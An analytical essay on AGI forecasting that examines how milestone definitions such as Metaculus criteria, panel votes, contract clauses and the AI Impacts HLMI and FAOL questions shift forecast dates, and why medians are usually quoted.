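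Because a system must meet all four conditions, the milestone arrives only when the last of them is met. Suppose a forecaster thinks that by some year there is a 95 percent chance of success on each of three conditions and a 40 percent chance on the model car, and that the four are independent. The chance that all four are met is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.34

Her forecast for general AI is then mostly a forecast about a toy car.

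Critics complain that the list is too weak and also that it is too strict. *In what year will we have AGI*, another prediction market, calls the stronger Metaculus question a good start and wants "something even stronger", but drops the robotics condition. Both complaints can be right. An AI might meet all four conditions and still be unable to hold down an office job for a week, while one that could replace every lawyer and programmer would fail if it couldn't put a model car together. The date for the question could therefore be too early or too late for someone who cares about office work.

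A developer can also train a system specifically to pass a published test. The same market page includes a suggestion that someone could probably pass the Turing test by fine-tuning existing models, which means training them further on that one task. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* calls the Turing test defunct, yet both Metaculus questions rely on one.

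Even these checklists leave a good deal to judgement. The stronger question requires a system to pass the Turing test "reliably", but a single demonstration is enough if Metaculus's administrators think the test was well designed. The early version of the weaker question could resolve on a "confident credible statement" by a system's developers. The question's author and two AI experts he chose would settle any dispute by majority vote.

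### A named judge

The Forecasting Research Institute relied much more on judgement in 2022, when it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2012–13 expert survey, would affirm that AGI existed by a given year.

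This passes the clairvoyance test rather well, because Bostrom either makes such a statement or he doesn't. It also avoids the problem of a stale checklist, since Bostrom can take account of abilities and weaknesses that nobody thought of in 2022. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
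| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Experts on AI | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Only 27 to 32 superforecasters and 12 to 15 experts answered, and just five of the experts specialized in AI, so the last row is weak evidence.

The trouble is that a forecaster has to predict what Bostrom will say as well as how AI will develop. His standard might be higher or lower than other people's, or he might prefer not to give his view publicly. He was born in 1973 and would be 127 in 2100, so the question for that year also needs a rule for how to settle it if he is dead.

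There is some evidence that the forecasters expected Bostrom to apply a fairly low standard. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of AGI by 2070, where AGI meant that cheap AI could fully substitute for human labour or had transformed the world to a comparable degree. The superforecasters' median was 13 percent and the experts' was 25 percent. Both are lower than the figures for the Bostrom question, even though this question allowed twenty more years. The comparison is rough, because many more people answered the later survey and they had no incentive to be accurate. Still, the simplest explanation is that the forecasters thought Bostrom would accept as AGI something well short of a full substitute for human workers.

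### A panel vote

A panel depends less on one person's standards. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, and for the year in which they expected this to happen. The institute gave them a definition to apply. AGI is a commercially available system that can

- outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, in every mainly non-physical occupation;
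- do so on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation;
- run at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour.

"Every" makes the first clause very demanding. A system that beat the professionals in all but one occupation would fail, even if that occupation employed only a few hundred people. The second clause is less demanding than it looks, because employers might still need a person for the remaining tenth of the tasks. An AI could meet that clause in medicine and law while every hospital and law firm still had to employ doctors and lawyers. It's also unclear whether the 90 percent refers to the number of tasks or the hours people spend on them.

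The cost clause allows an AI to cost several times as much as a person. If an analyst costs $60 an hour, an AI that does an hour's worth of her work for $300 still qualifies, though few employers would choose it unless it was much faster.

"Commercially available" excludes any system a company keeps to itself. This could matter soon. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI has abandoned the planned rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. If a company did the same with a system that met every other clause, the panel would have to say that AGI didn't exist.

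A footnote to the institute's results summarizes the target more loosely, describing AGI as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Matching the best person in a profession is much harder than beating nine in ten people in it, so a reader who sees only the footnote will picture a different event.

The clairvoyant doesn't need to resolve any of these difficulties, because she only has to count votes. This is the attraction of the method, but the pseudonymous blogger titotal objects that it makes the institute measure forecasts of a vote rather than of AGI. A panellist should give an earlier date than she would for AGI itself if she thinks her colleagues are easily impressed, and a later one if she thinks they will keep raising their standards. The membership will also change many times before 2100, so today's panellists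 are mostly predicting how people who are not yet on the panel will vote.

The objection is correct, but its importance depends on how closely the vote is likely to match the event. If the panel took three years to recognise AGI, the date would be three years later, which is a small change compared with the 26 years between the experts' 25 and 75 percent dates. The effect on the probability that AGI arrives at all could be larger, because some people may never be willing to say that a machine has general intelligence. If they make up half of a future panel, the vote fails whatever the machine can do.

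### A contract

Microsoft and OpenAI had a stronger reason than most forecasters to care about the definition of AGI, because their contract made payments depend on it. Under the terms OpenAI announced in October 2025, it would share revenue with Microsoft until an expert panel verified that AGI had arrived. An early verdict would benefit OpenAI at Microsoft's expense, so both companies had reason to want outsiders to decide.

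The same agreement also used a cruder measure, computing power, which an engineer can check without deciding what intelligence is. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared that AGI had arrived, limits on computing power would apply to the models.

OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement on 27 February 2026, quoted by Willison (2026), that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. Two months later they changed the deal. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a licence, now non-exclusive, to OpenAI's models and products through 2032.

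Willison, a software developer who had followed the clause for some time, took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause no longer applied, "as far as I can tell". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports its removal without that hedge. The two companies have in effect replaced a milestone with two calendar dates.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, and Microsoft thought this might break the existing contract. The difficulty of defining AGI may also have contributed. Both companies said they wanted more clarity and predictability, and a payment schedule that depended on a panel's view of AGI can't have offered much of either.

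### Precision against relevance

Milestones that are easier to settle are often less relevant to what people wanted to know. A calendar date is the extreme case, since it is as precise as a criterion can be but has nothing to do with AI.

Ord defends a vague milestone for this reason. His examples in *Broad Timelines* include a possible AI takeover, faster technological progress, and AI making half of all people permanently unemployable. One reader objected that these might happen at quite different times, that people could argue for years about whether AI was able to take over, and that it was unclear how to tell the permanently unemployable from the merely unemployed.

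Ord agreed that his examples were vague and could happen at different times, but said he knew of no precise definition that would serve his purpose, which is to work out by when AI safety work must have taken effect. If he instead forecast the automation of 99 percent of current fully remote jobs, he would need a second forecast of how that date relates to the deadline he cares about. He would also have to think hard about the last 1 percent of jobs, some of which people might reserve for humans because of legal responsibility or personal relationships. Those jobs could determine the date without having any bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

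Changing a milestone's threshold by one percentage point can move its date by years. Suppose AI can do 90 percent of remote jobs in 2032, and the share it can't do halves every two years after that. To reach a threshold of 99 percent, that share has to fall from 10 percent to 1 percent, which takes 3.3 halvings, so the milestone arrives in the second half of 2038. With a threshold of 98 percent, it would arrive two years earlier. If the law reserves 1.5 percent of the jobs for people, AI never reaches 99 percent, even though the world would look almost the same as if the law reserved only half a percent.

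Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for the cloud by bringing ropes, but once they are in the mist they can't say exactly when they entered it. Likewise, a loose definition of AGI can be enough for planning, but it makes forecasts hard to score, because scoring them requires saying when AGI arrived.

Samotsvety's forecasters used an adversarial Turing test as their milestone but discussed economic impact and existential risk as alternatives. Existential risk is closer to what many of them care about, but an existential catastrophe may leave nobody to settle the question, so economic impact is the more practical of the two.

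The survey after the 2022 tournament defined "transformative AI" in precise economic terms, as any scenario in which world output in one year exceeded 115 percent of the highest output in any earlier year. Because the comparison is with the earlier peak, fast growth during a recovery doesn't count on its own. If output fell from 100 to 80 in a disaster and then grew by 18 percent, it would reach only 94.4. But the definition doesn't require any AI, so a large enough advance in energy would also meet it.

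A precise definition is also of little use if respondents don't take it in. The same survey included a second question about the same growth threshold, this time without the label "transformative AI" and with a deadline of 2100 instead of 2070. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first. The medians that Hadshar reports go the other way:

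| Group | "Transformative AI" by 2070 | Growth above 15% by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 16% | 10% |
| Experts on AI | 15% | 5% |

The difference among superforecasters is small enough to ignore, but the AI experts gave the longer period a third of the probability. There were only 23 experts, and they may have answered in a hurry, but it seems likely that some respondents were thinking about the phrase "transformative AI" rather than the growth figure meant to define it. If so, better wording alone wouldn't have helped. The same may be true on Metaculus, where nobody knows how many forecasters have read the conditions closely.

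Forecasters can use more than one kind of milestone. Someone who cares about the danger from AI could give a date for a milestone that people can check, and then say how much earlier or later she expects the danger to come. Readers could score the date even while they argue about the gap.

### Whether AGI has already arrived

These problems were fairly theoretical while AGI seemed decades away. In 2026 people began to disagree about whether it was already here. In February an article in *Nature* argued that existing AI should count as AGI. Ord would require a bit more, but he accepts that the matter is debatable.

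The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September intensified the argument. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that in a couple of years people would look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time. "I think it might be about this model," he said, according to Live Science. He was predicting a future judgement, rather like the tournament question about Bostrom, but he didn't name a judge.

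Part of the excitement came from Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games, all of which people can solve. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, the software that connects the model to the games, and 99.9 percent with a second one. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The second also preserves its hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work. Even "Astra scores at least 90 percent on ARC-AGI-3" therefore fails the clairvoyance test, because the clairvoyant would have to ask which harness the speaker meant.

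ARC Prize refused to call Astra AGI. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes the foundation as "not claiming that it is AGI" and its co-founder Mike Knoop as saying that the evidence is lacking. The refusal follows from ARC Prize's definition of AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its tests are meant to measure the gap that remains, so a perfect score shows only that this test can't find one.

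The position is reasonable, but it leaves no obvious point at which the foundation would have to accept that AGI had been reached. No finite set of games can cover "any skill", and ARC Prize builds harder tests as AI improves. Someone who forecasts AGI in this sense would need to specify which test, or how many tests, would be enough.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the claims made for language models, also denies that success on the test proves AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the system impressive and says the key question is how robust its abilities are. He suspects that it will have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world and do best where answers are easy to verify. People can find out whether he is right by using the model, but that would not settle an argument over the word "AGI".

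The published figures weren't stable either. The Next Web reports that Emily Forlini of *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that five of the figures had changed. Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back. Such changes may be innocent corrections, but if a question can resolve on a developer's statement, as the early version of Metaculus's weaker question could, its rules need to specify which copy of the statement counts.

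In a poll of 103 researchers, 23 of them (22.3 percent) said that AGI exists. Under a majority rule like the Forecasting Research Institute's, 52 would have had to say so for AGI to count as having arrived. The true share among similar researchers could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 31 percent, which is still well short of half. The 23 may have a lower standard for AGI than their colleagues, rather than a higher opinion of current systems. If a forecaster tells such a group that her median for AGI is 2035 without defining it, about a fifth of them will think she is predicting something that has already happened.

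## How far the choice of milestone moves the date

The AI Impacts surveys give the clearest measure of how much a milestone's wording matters. The organisers have asked AI researchers four times since 2016 to forecast the dates of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers every occupation. The 50 percent date for FAOL has been between 56 and 104 years later than the one for HLMI.

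In 2016 and 2022 the organisers invited researchers who had recently published at two leading AI conferences, and in 2023 they expanded the pool to five conferences and a journal. Grace and colleagues wrote to 18,459 working email addresses in 2023, offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, and received 2,778 replies (15 percent). They gave each participant a random selection of the questions, so 1,714 people answered the one on HLMI and 774 the one on FAOL. Each person gave three points on a probability curve. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, then averaged the curves. The 50 percent date is when the averaged curve reaches 50 percent.

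The fourth survey ran in December 2024, but its results only came out in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the organisers sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after excluding those from people invited by mistake.

| Survey | Answers on HLMI | Answers on FAOL | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
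| 2016 | 259 | 97 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 461 | 202 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 1,714 | 774 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 respondents in all | 1,580 respondents in all | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The early FAOL dates depend on few answers, so the jump from 77 years to 104 may not mean much. Grace and colleagues also give the 2016 date as 2138 in one place and 2136 in another.

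The gap has narrowed since 2022, but mainly because both dates have come closer. In 2016 respondents put HLMI 45 years away and FAOL 122 years away, or 2.7 times as far. In 2024 the waits were 18 and 74 years, so FAOL was 4.1 times as far away, the highest ratio so far.

### Why FAOL should not come later

The date for FAOL should be the same as the date for HLMI, or earlier. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can do everything a nurse does in a shift, including deciding what to do next, so they can do the nurse's job. FAOL also looks slightly easier to reach, because it only requires that machines could be built for each job, while HLMI requires machines that can do the work.

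In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organisers randomly assigned some participants the HLMI question and others the FAOL question, so no individual respondent contradicted himself. Someone who saw both might well have noticed the inconsistency and brought the dates together. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have had much the same opinions about AI, so something about the questions must have produced the gap.

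In their RAND paper, Sarma and colleagues cite the gap as an example of a framing effect, in which a change of wording changes the answer. But they mistakenly give Müller and Bostrom's wording for HLMI. Under that wording, the gap would need little explanation, since a machine could do most jobs adequately long before it could do all of them better than anyone.

Readers often see only one of the two dates. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Of the seven that gave a date for either milestone, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. The sample is small, but it suggests that many people have heard that AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047 without hearing about the 2116 date for FAOL.

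Adamczewski's remedy is to treat the questions as two versions of one question and combine the answers. With some other changes to the method, this gives a 50 percent date of 2073. A single date stops readers from choosing whichever of the two they prefer. But if the two groups were thinking about different events, 2073 isn't a forecast of either, and few respondents would recognise it as their own view. It seems better to report both dates and say that nobody knows why they differ.

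### Testing the explanations

Only the HLMI question came with an instruction to assume that scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption". The FAOL respondents may have given later dates because they allowed for wars or economic collapse.

The published figures allow a rough test. When Adamczewski reran the original analysis, the average curve for FAOL reached 20 percent in 2051. The curve for HLMI had already reached 50 percent by 2047. If disruption were the only difference between the questions, it would have to block or delay automation in at least

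1 − 0.20/0.50 = 60%

of the cases in which automation would otherwise have arrived by 2051. It's hard to believe that AI researchers expect that much trouble in under thirty years. If they thought there was a 10 percent chance that disruption would stop automation altogether, the 50 percent date would move to the point where the undisrupted curve reaches 56 percent. That is roughly a decade later at most, so the instruction may explain some of the gap but probably not much.

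The preliminary questions are a more promising explanation. FAOL respondents first gave dates for four named jobs, and then for one they expected to be among the last to become automatable. Full automation can't come before the last job is automatable, so they had already committed themselves to a late date before they reached the main question. HLMI respondents had no such prompt to look for the hardest task.

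The 2023 survey suggests that respondents asked about HLMI, which covers every task, didn't think of the most difficult tasks on their own. The survey also covered 39 separate tasks, and Grace and colleagues report that the 50 percent date for solving a famous open problem in mathematics was 27 years away, while the date for HLMI was only 24. These dates don't strictly contradict each other, because a machine could be better than people at a problem that neither can solve.

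The search for the last job can't be the whole explanation, though. Even before they had to think of a last job, respondents for some reason gave later dates for surgeon and for AI researcher than other respondents gave for HLMI, which covers all tasks. AI Impacts could measure the effect of the preliminary questions by leaving them out for a random half of the FAOL group.

Grace and colleagues' results fit badly with their suggestion that people picture physical work only when they think about occupations. Respondents expected a machine to be able to wire a new house within 17 years, well before HLMI and about 76 years before FAOL. They expected the job of AI researcher, which involves hardly any physical work, to be automated later than that of surgeon. When they named a job that would be among the last to be automated, 91 answers were in computing and mathematics, the largest category,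 followed by 77 in science and 56 in healthcare. Some respondents may have been naming their own job, but they evidently weren't thinking mainly about physical work.

Another possibility is that respondents read FAOL as asking whether employers will actually replace people. The wording rules this out, but respondents were paid $50 and might have missed it if they were hurrying. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi suggests one form of this mistake, in which respondents expect people to bar AI from at least one job, or expect some human somewhere to keep doing some work. A single exception would delay "full" automation indefinitely.

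The pattern of answers fits this explanation fairly well. Adamczewski looked at the probability each respondent's curve gave to FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, and found one large cluster near zero and another near 100 percent. The HLMI answers were never as sharply divided. We would expect two clusters if some people were answering a question about what machines can do and others a question about what society will allow. A real disagreement about whether machines will ever be able to do the hardest jobs could also produce two clusters, but it should have split the HLMI answers in the same way.

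Other answers in the survey fit the HLMI date better than the FAOL date. Grace and colleagues asked people how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance during their time in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median respondent's area would reach that level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This extrapolation is crude because the areas don't cover all human work and most respondents thought progress had been speeding up.

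A separate group of 282 people had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and estimate the chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within thirty years of it. Their median was 60 percent, which seems hard to reconcile with a gap of 69 years between HLMI and machines becoming better than humans at every profession.

Grace and colleagues also compared their dates with four other forecasts based mainly on judgement, whose medians ran from 2039 to 2060. The HLMI date falls within that range, but the FAOL date, 2116, is more than half a century later. The comparison is loose because the other forecasters used their own milestones, but it gives another reason to distrust 2116 as a forecast of what machines will be able to do.

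The most likely explanation for the gap seems to be that the HLMI question makes people forget the hardest tasks, while the FAOL question reminds them of the hardest jobs and leads some of them to think about adoption. In that case, the HLMI date of 2047 is earlier than these researchers would believe on reflection, and the FAOL date is later.

### The gap at other probabilities

The 69-year gap in the 2023 survey is the gap between the 50 percent dates. At other probabilities it is very different:

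| Probability | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 2037 | 10 years |
| 20% | 2031 | 2051 | 20 years |
| 50% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 80% | 2110 | 2843 | 733 years |

The 20 and 80 percent dates come from Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, which put the 50 percent date for FAOL at 2110 instead of 2116. The year 2843 shows how little agreement there was that full automation would ever come, though it shouldn't be taken seriously as a forecast.

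The small gap at 10 percent in the first row is partly a result of averaging, so it doesn't show that the choice of milestone hardly matters. Suppose nine out of ten people are sure that an event won't happen this century and the tenth is sure that it will happen within ten years. The average probability for the next ten years is 10 percent, even though nine of the ten think there is no chance. The average FAOL curve is a little like this, because most respondents gave very low probabilities for the coming decades and a minority gave high ones.

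The answers from individuals show a larger gap at the early end. About half the respondents gave the number of years until they thought a milestone would have a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of having arrived. The median answers were:

| Probability | Years until HLMI | Years until FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 40 | 35 years |
| 50% | 20 | 70 | 50 years |
| 90% | 50 | 100 | 50 years |

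For the median respondent in each group, then, the gap is several decades at every probability. In the averages, the 10 percent date depends largely on people who expect full automation soon, and the 80 percent date on people who doubt it will ever come.

### Other pairs of milestones

Most forecasters who publish dates for two milestones put them much closer together. In July 2026 the Metaculus medians were August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system, a gap of about four years. The second question has harder conditions, such as assembling the model car. Metaculus users can see both questions, so they are less likely than AI Impacts respondents to give inconsistent dates.

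The Metaculus dates have moved a lot. Grace and colleagues report a median forecast of 2039 made in 2023 and one of 2031 made in 2025, apparently for the stronger question. If so, the date forecast in July 2026 was about a year later than the one forecast in 2025, even though AI had improved quickly in the meantime and Metaculus had made the exam condition easier.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts his milestones even closer together. At the start of 2026 his median was late 2029 for the Automated Coder, which could replace an AI company's programmers, and the end of 2030 for TED-AI, which would match top human experts. That spring he brought the Automated Coder forward to mid-2028. This revision was larger than the gap between the two milestones, so mistaking one for the other would have changed the date by less.

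| Forecaster | Earlier milestone | Later milestone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents, December 2024 | HLMI, 2042 | FAOL, 2098 | 56 years |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | Weakly general AI, August 2028 | First general AI system, October 2032 | About 4 years |
| Kokotajlo, start of 2026 | Automated Coder, late 2029 | TED-AI, end of 2030 | About 1 year |

A change of definition can also make it impossible to tell whether opinion has moved. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at the same two conferences that AI Impacts used. Their results would have been a useful point between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but Zhang's team reworded many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). If their date differed from the other two by ten years, nobody could tell how much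 of the difference came from the wording.

### How the pace of progress affects the spacing

Kokotajlo's two milestones are close together because he thinks AI that can write code will speed up AI research. A forecaster who doesn't expect this speedup will put them further apart, even if she agrees with him about when the first will arrive.

A simple calculation shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that getting from the Automated Coder to TED-AI takes as much progress as AI researchers would make in ten years at the pace they had reached just before the Automated Coder arrived. If progress then runs at s times that pace, the gap between the milestones is

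10/s years

If the pace of progress doesn't change, the gap is ten years. If progress becomes three times as fast, the gap is 3.3 years, and if it becomes ten times as fast, the gap is one year. If research slows to half its former pace, perhaps because companies can't keep buying more computing power, the gap is twenty years.

The pace might also keep rising, because each improvement in AI helps with the next one. If it doubles every year after the Automated Coder arrives, the progress made in T years is

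(2^T − 1)/ln 2

This reaches ten after almost exactly three years. By then, research is going eight times as fast as when the Automated Coder arrived.

Experts disagree about how likely such a speed-up is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that the pace of AI progress would soon triple, with two years bringing as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Forecasters who specialise in AI gave a median of 20 percent, and superforecasters gave 8 percent. The estimate rose to 18 percent, apparently among the superforecasters, if AI were to outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

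The conditional figure is more relevant here because the question is what happens after AI becomes good at research. Even then, the forecasters thought a tripling was unlikely. The report mentions two reasons for doubt, both of which would remain even if coding got faster. Researchers have to handle goals that nobody has clearly defined, and it takes them a long time to find out whether a new algorithm has improved a model.

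AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist. They gave a median chance of 20 percent that technological progress would become dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten, within two years of HLMI, and 80 percent within thirty years. It seems obvious to thezvi that machines better than people at everything would make progress ten times as fast. His view is reasonable, since "everything" includes research, but two years may be too short because scientists would still have to wait for experiments to finish and builders would still have to put up factories.

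The 80 percent figure makes the FAOL date even harder to understand. If progress became ten times as fast thirty years after HLMI, and not before, the 69 years between HLMI and FAOL would bring as much progress as 420 years at the old pace (30 years' worth before the speedup and 390 after it). It's difficult to see what could take that long when machines can already do every task.

Researchers' views about the pace of progress may depend partly on where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Twenty-five interviews are too few to tell how common each view is, but the difference could affect the surveys. According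 to Portfolio, the organisers of the AI Impacts survey think it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey draws its names. If company researchers do expect faster progress, a more balanced sample would probably put successive milestones closer together.

Faster research makes less difference when the later milestone depends on what people do with AI. If a capability takes two more years of research and firms then need twenty years to reorganise their work around it, making research ten times as fast only reduces the total from 22 years to 20.2. Someone who thinks AI will spread as slowly as electric power did in American factories will therefore expect its economic effects decades after the capability, however soon she expects the capability to arrive.

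A forecaster who expects fast research and slow adoption might put the Automated Coder and TED-AI a year apart, and then expect another twenty years before AI does most paid work. Her date for "AGI" would depend much more on whether the term means a capability or a change in the economy than on which of the two capability milestones it refers to.

The gap between two 50 percent dates can also hide how unsure a forecaster is about the pace of progress between them. Suppose she is certain that the Automated Coder will arrive in 2028. She gives a 55 percent chance to a fast path that leads to TED-AI in 2029 and a 45 percent chance to a slow one that leads to it in 2048. Her median for TED-AI is 2029, a year after the Automated Coder. If she becomes slightly more doubtful and swaps the two percentages, her median jumps to 2048 and the gap grows to twenty years, even though her opinion has hardly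 changed. When a forecaster publishes medians a year apart, it helps to know how likely she thinks a much longer gap is.

### Disagreement about a single milestone

Agreeing on a definition would not remove most of the disagreement about AI timelines. The AI Impacts answers on HLMI differ even though everyone in this group saw the same definition and instructions. Adamczewski gives the spread of the 2023 answers among those who stated the number of years until each probability. Fifteen percent of people gave a date earlier than the 15th percentile, and 15 percent gave one later than the 85th.

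| Probability of HLMI | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 years | 5 years | 20 years |
| 50% | 7 years | 20 years | 50 years |
| 90% | 15 years | 50 years | 100 years |

The respondent at the 15th percentile put the 50 percent date 7 years away, in 2030, and the one at the 85th put it 50 years away, in 2073. This 43-year gap is nearly as large as the 50-year gap between the median answers for HLMI and FAOL. Three in ten respondents gave dates outside the range from 2030 to 2073.

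Some respondents disagree so strongly that their ranges don't overlap. At least 15 percent thought there was a 90 percent chance of HLMI within 15 years, while at least another 15 percent thought the chance wouldn't reach 10 percent for 20 years or more. The two groups can't both be well informed about how fast AI is progressing, unless they understood the question differently.

Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed dates disagreed just as much. Their estimates of the chance of HLMI within twenty years ranged from 4 percent at the 15th percentile to 75 percent at the 85th.

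The answers on FAOL were even more spread out, with a 50 percent date 20 years away at the 15th percentile and 200 years away at the 85th. The median for HLMI was also 20 years away. So although the typical answers to the two questions are decades apart, roughly one FAOL respondent in seven expected full automation at least as soon as the typical HLMI respondent expected machines to manage every task.

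Background explains only a little of this. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI eleven years earlier than the rest. Neither years worked in the field nor citation count made a significant difference.

Many respondents didn't seem to know how divided they were. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, 44 percent answered "Not much" and only 10 percent "A lot". Some of the 44 percent must have been right, since many answers lay near the middle, but an AI researcher who assumes that a colleague shares her timeline could easily be wrong by twenty years.

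People who are given the same definition may picture different events, so part of the remaining spread may come from interpretation. This is clearer in the October 2026 poll of 103 researchers in which 22.3 percent said that AGI exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the poll, which the website Cybernews ran, defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Another 24.3 percent expected such a system within two years, 19.4 percent in three to five years, and 3.9 percent never. People who agree about what current models can do might still disagree about whether that amounts to "a wide range of intellectual tasks".

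Researchers in the same poll also disagreed about whether current methods can produce AGI. Of those polled, 52.4 percent thought it would require a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4 percent thought current methods were enough, and 26.2 percent thought they might be. It was a small online poll, and its exact percentages may not hold for the whole field. But a researcher who thinks current methods are enough can estimate a date by extending the trend in what AI can do, while one who expects to need a breakthrough has to guess when somebody will make it. Even if they agreed completely on the definition of AGI, they could have good reason to give dates decades apart.

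## Why the date quoted is usually the 50 percent date

Most of the dates compared so far are 50 percent dates, whether they came from surveys, prediction sites or modelling groups. Any of these forecasters could have published a different date without changing her mind. In the invented forecast, the mode and the mean follow from the median of 10 years and the spread parameter of 0.8:

- mode: 10 × e^(−0.8²) = 5.3 years away
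- mean: 10 × e^(0.8²/2) = 13.8 years away

The spread appears in both formulas, so the three dates are further apart when the forecaster is less certain. If the spread were 0.2, the mode would be 9.6 years away and the mean 10.2, and it would hardly matter which date she quoted. People who forecast AGI are usually much less certain than that.

### The case for the median

If a forecast gives any chance that AGI never arrives, the mean arrival date is infinitely far away, but the median is still a finite date as long as that chance is below one half. For example, a forecaster who gives a 99 percent chance to AGI arriving in 2030 and a 1 percent chance to "never" has a median of 2030. The chance of "never" can still make the median later.

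The forecaster could get a finite mean by averaging only over the cases in which the milestone arrives, but that mean can fall when she becomes more pessimistic. Suppose the forecaster with the invented distribution decides that if AI takes longer than 27.9 years, it will never come. Her average over the remaining cases falls from 13.8 years to 10.5, while her median stays at 10.

The median also doesn't depend on how far the late tail extends. In the invented forecast, the latest tenth of the probability contributes 4.3 of the 13.8 years in the mean. If the forecaster made every wait in that tenth ten times as long, so that 40 years became 400, her mean would rise to 53 years but her median would stay the same. For most purposes that is an advantage, because hardly anyone has a considered view on whether a very late AGI would come in 2070 or 2400.

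The same thing happens when the average is across people instead of across one person's possible dates. Müller and Bostrom let their respondents choose any year up to 5000 for high-level machine intelligence, with these results:

| Probability | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2036 |
| 50% | 2040 | 2081 |
| 90% | 2075 | 2183 |

"Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence: A Survey of Expert Opinion" explains that an answer can be extremely late but can't be extremely early. With about 160 answers, a single respondent who changed 2040 to 5000 would raise the mean by about 18 years. The choice of average also affects which group of experts appears to expect the earlier date. The median 50 percent date was 2040 among people who had attended conferences on AGI and 2050 among the most-cited authors in AI, but the mean was 2073 for the conference attendees and 2072 for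 the most-cited authors.

Respondents could also answer "never". Seven did so for the 50 percent date and 28, about one in six, for the 90 percent date. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages. A median, unlike a mean, can include "never" by counting it as later than any year. If they also left these answers out of the medians, the reported 2075 for the 90 percent date is earlier than the median of all the answers.

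Statisticians often justify the median on the grounds that it minimizes the expected size of the error. Suppose a forecaster must name one date and will pay a dollar for every year by which she misses. If more than half of the probability lies after her date, she should move it a little later, because she is more likely to save money than to lose it. For the same reason, she should move it earlier if more than half lies before it. She can't improve on the median, which has half of the probability on each side.

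Other penalties favour other dates. The mean minimises the average squared error, which punishes large misses heavily, and the mode gives roughly the best chance of being almost exactly right. For the invented forecast:

| Date named | Chance of being within six months | Average miss | Root-mean-square miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode, 5.3 years | 6.9% | 9.2 years | 15.6 years |
| Median, 10 years | 5.0% | 7.9 years | 13.6 years |
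| Mean, 13.8 years | 3.3% | 8.6 years | 13.0 years |

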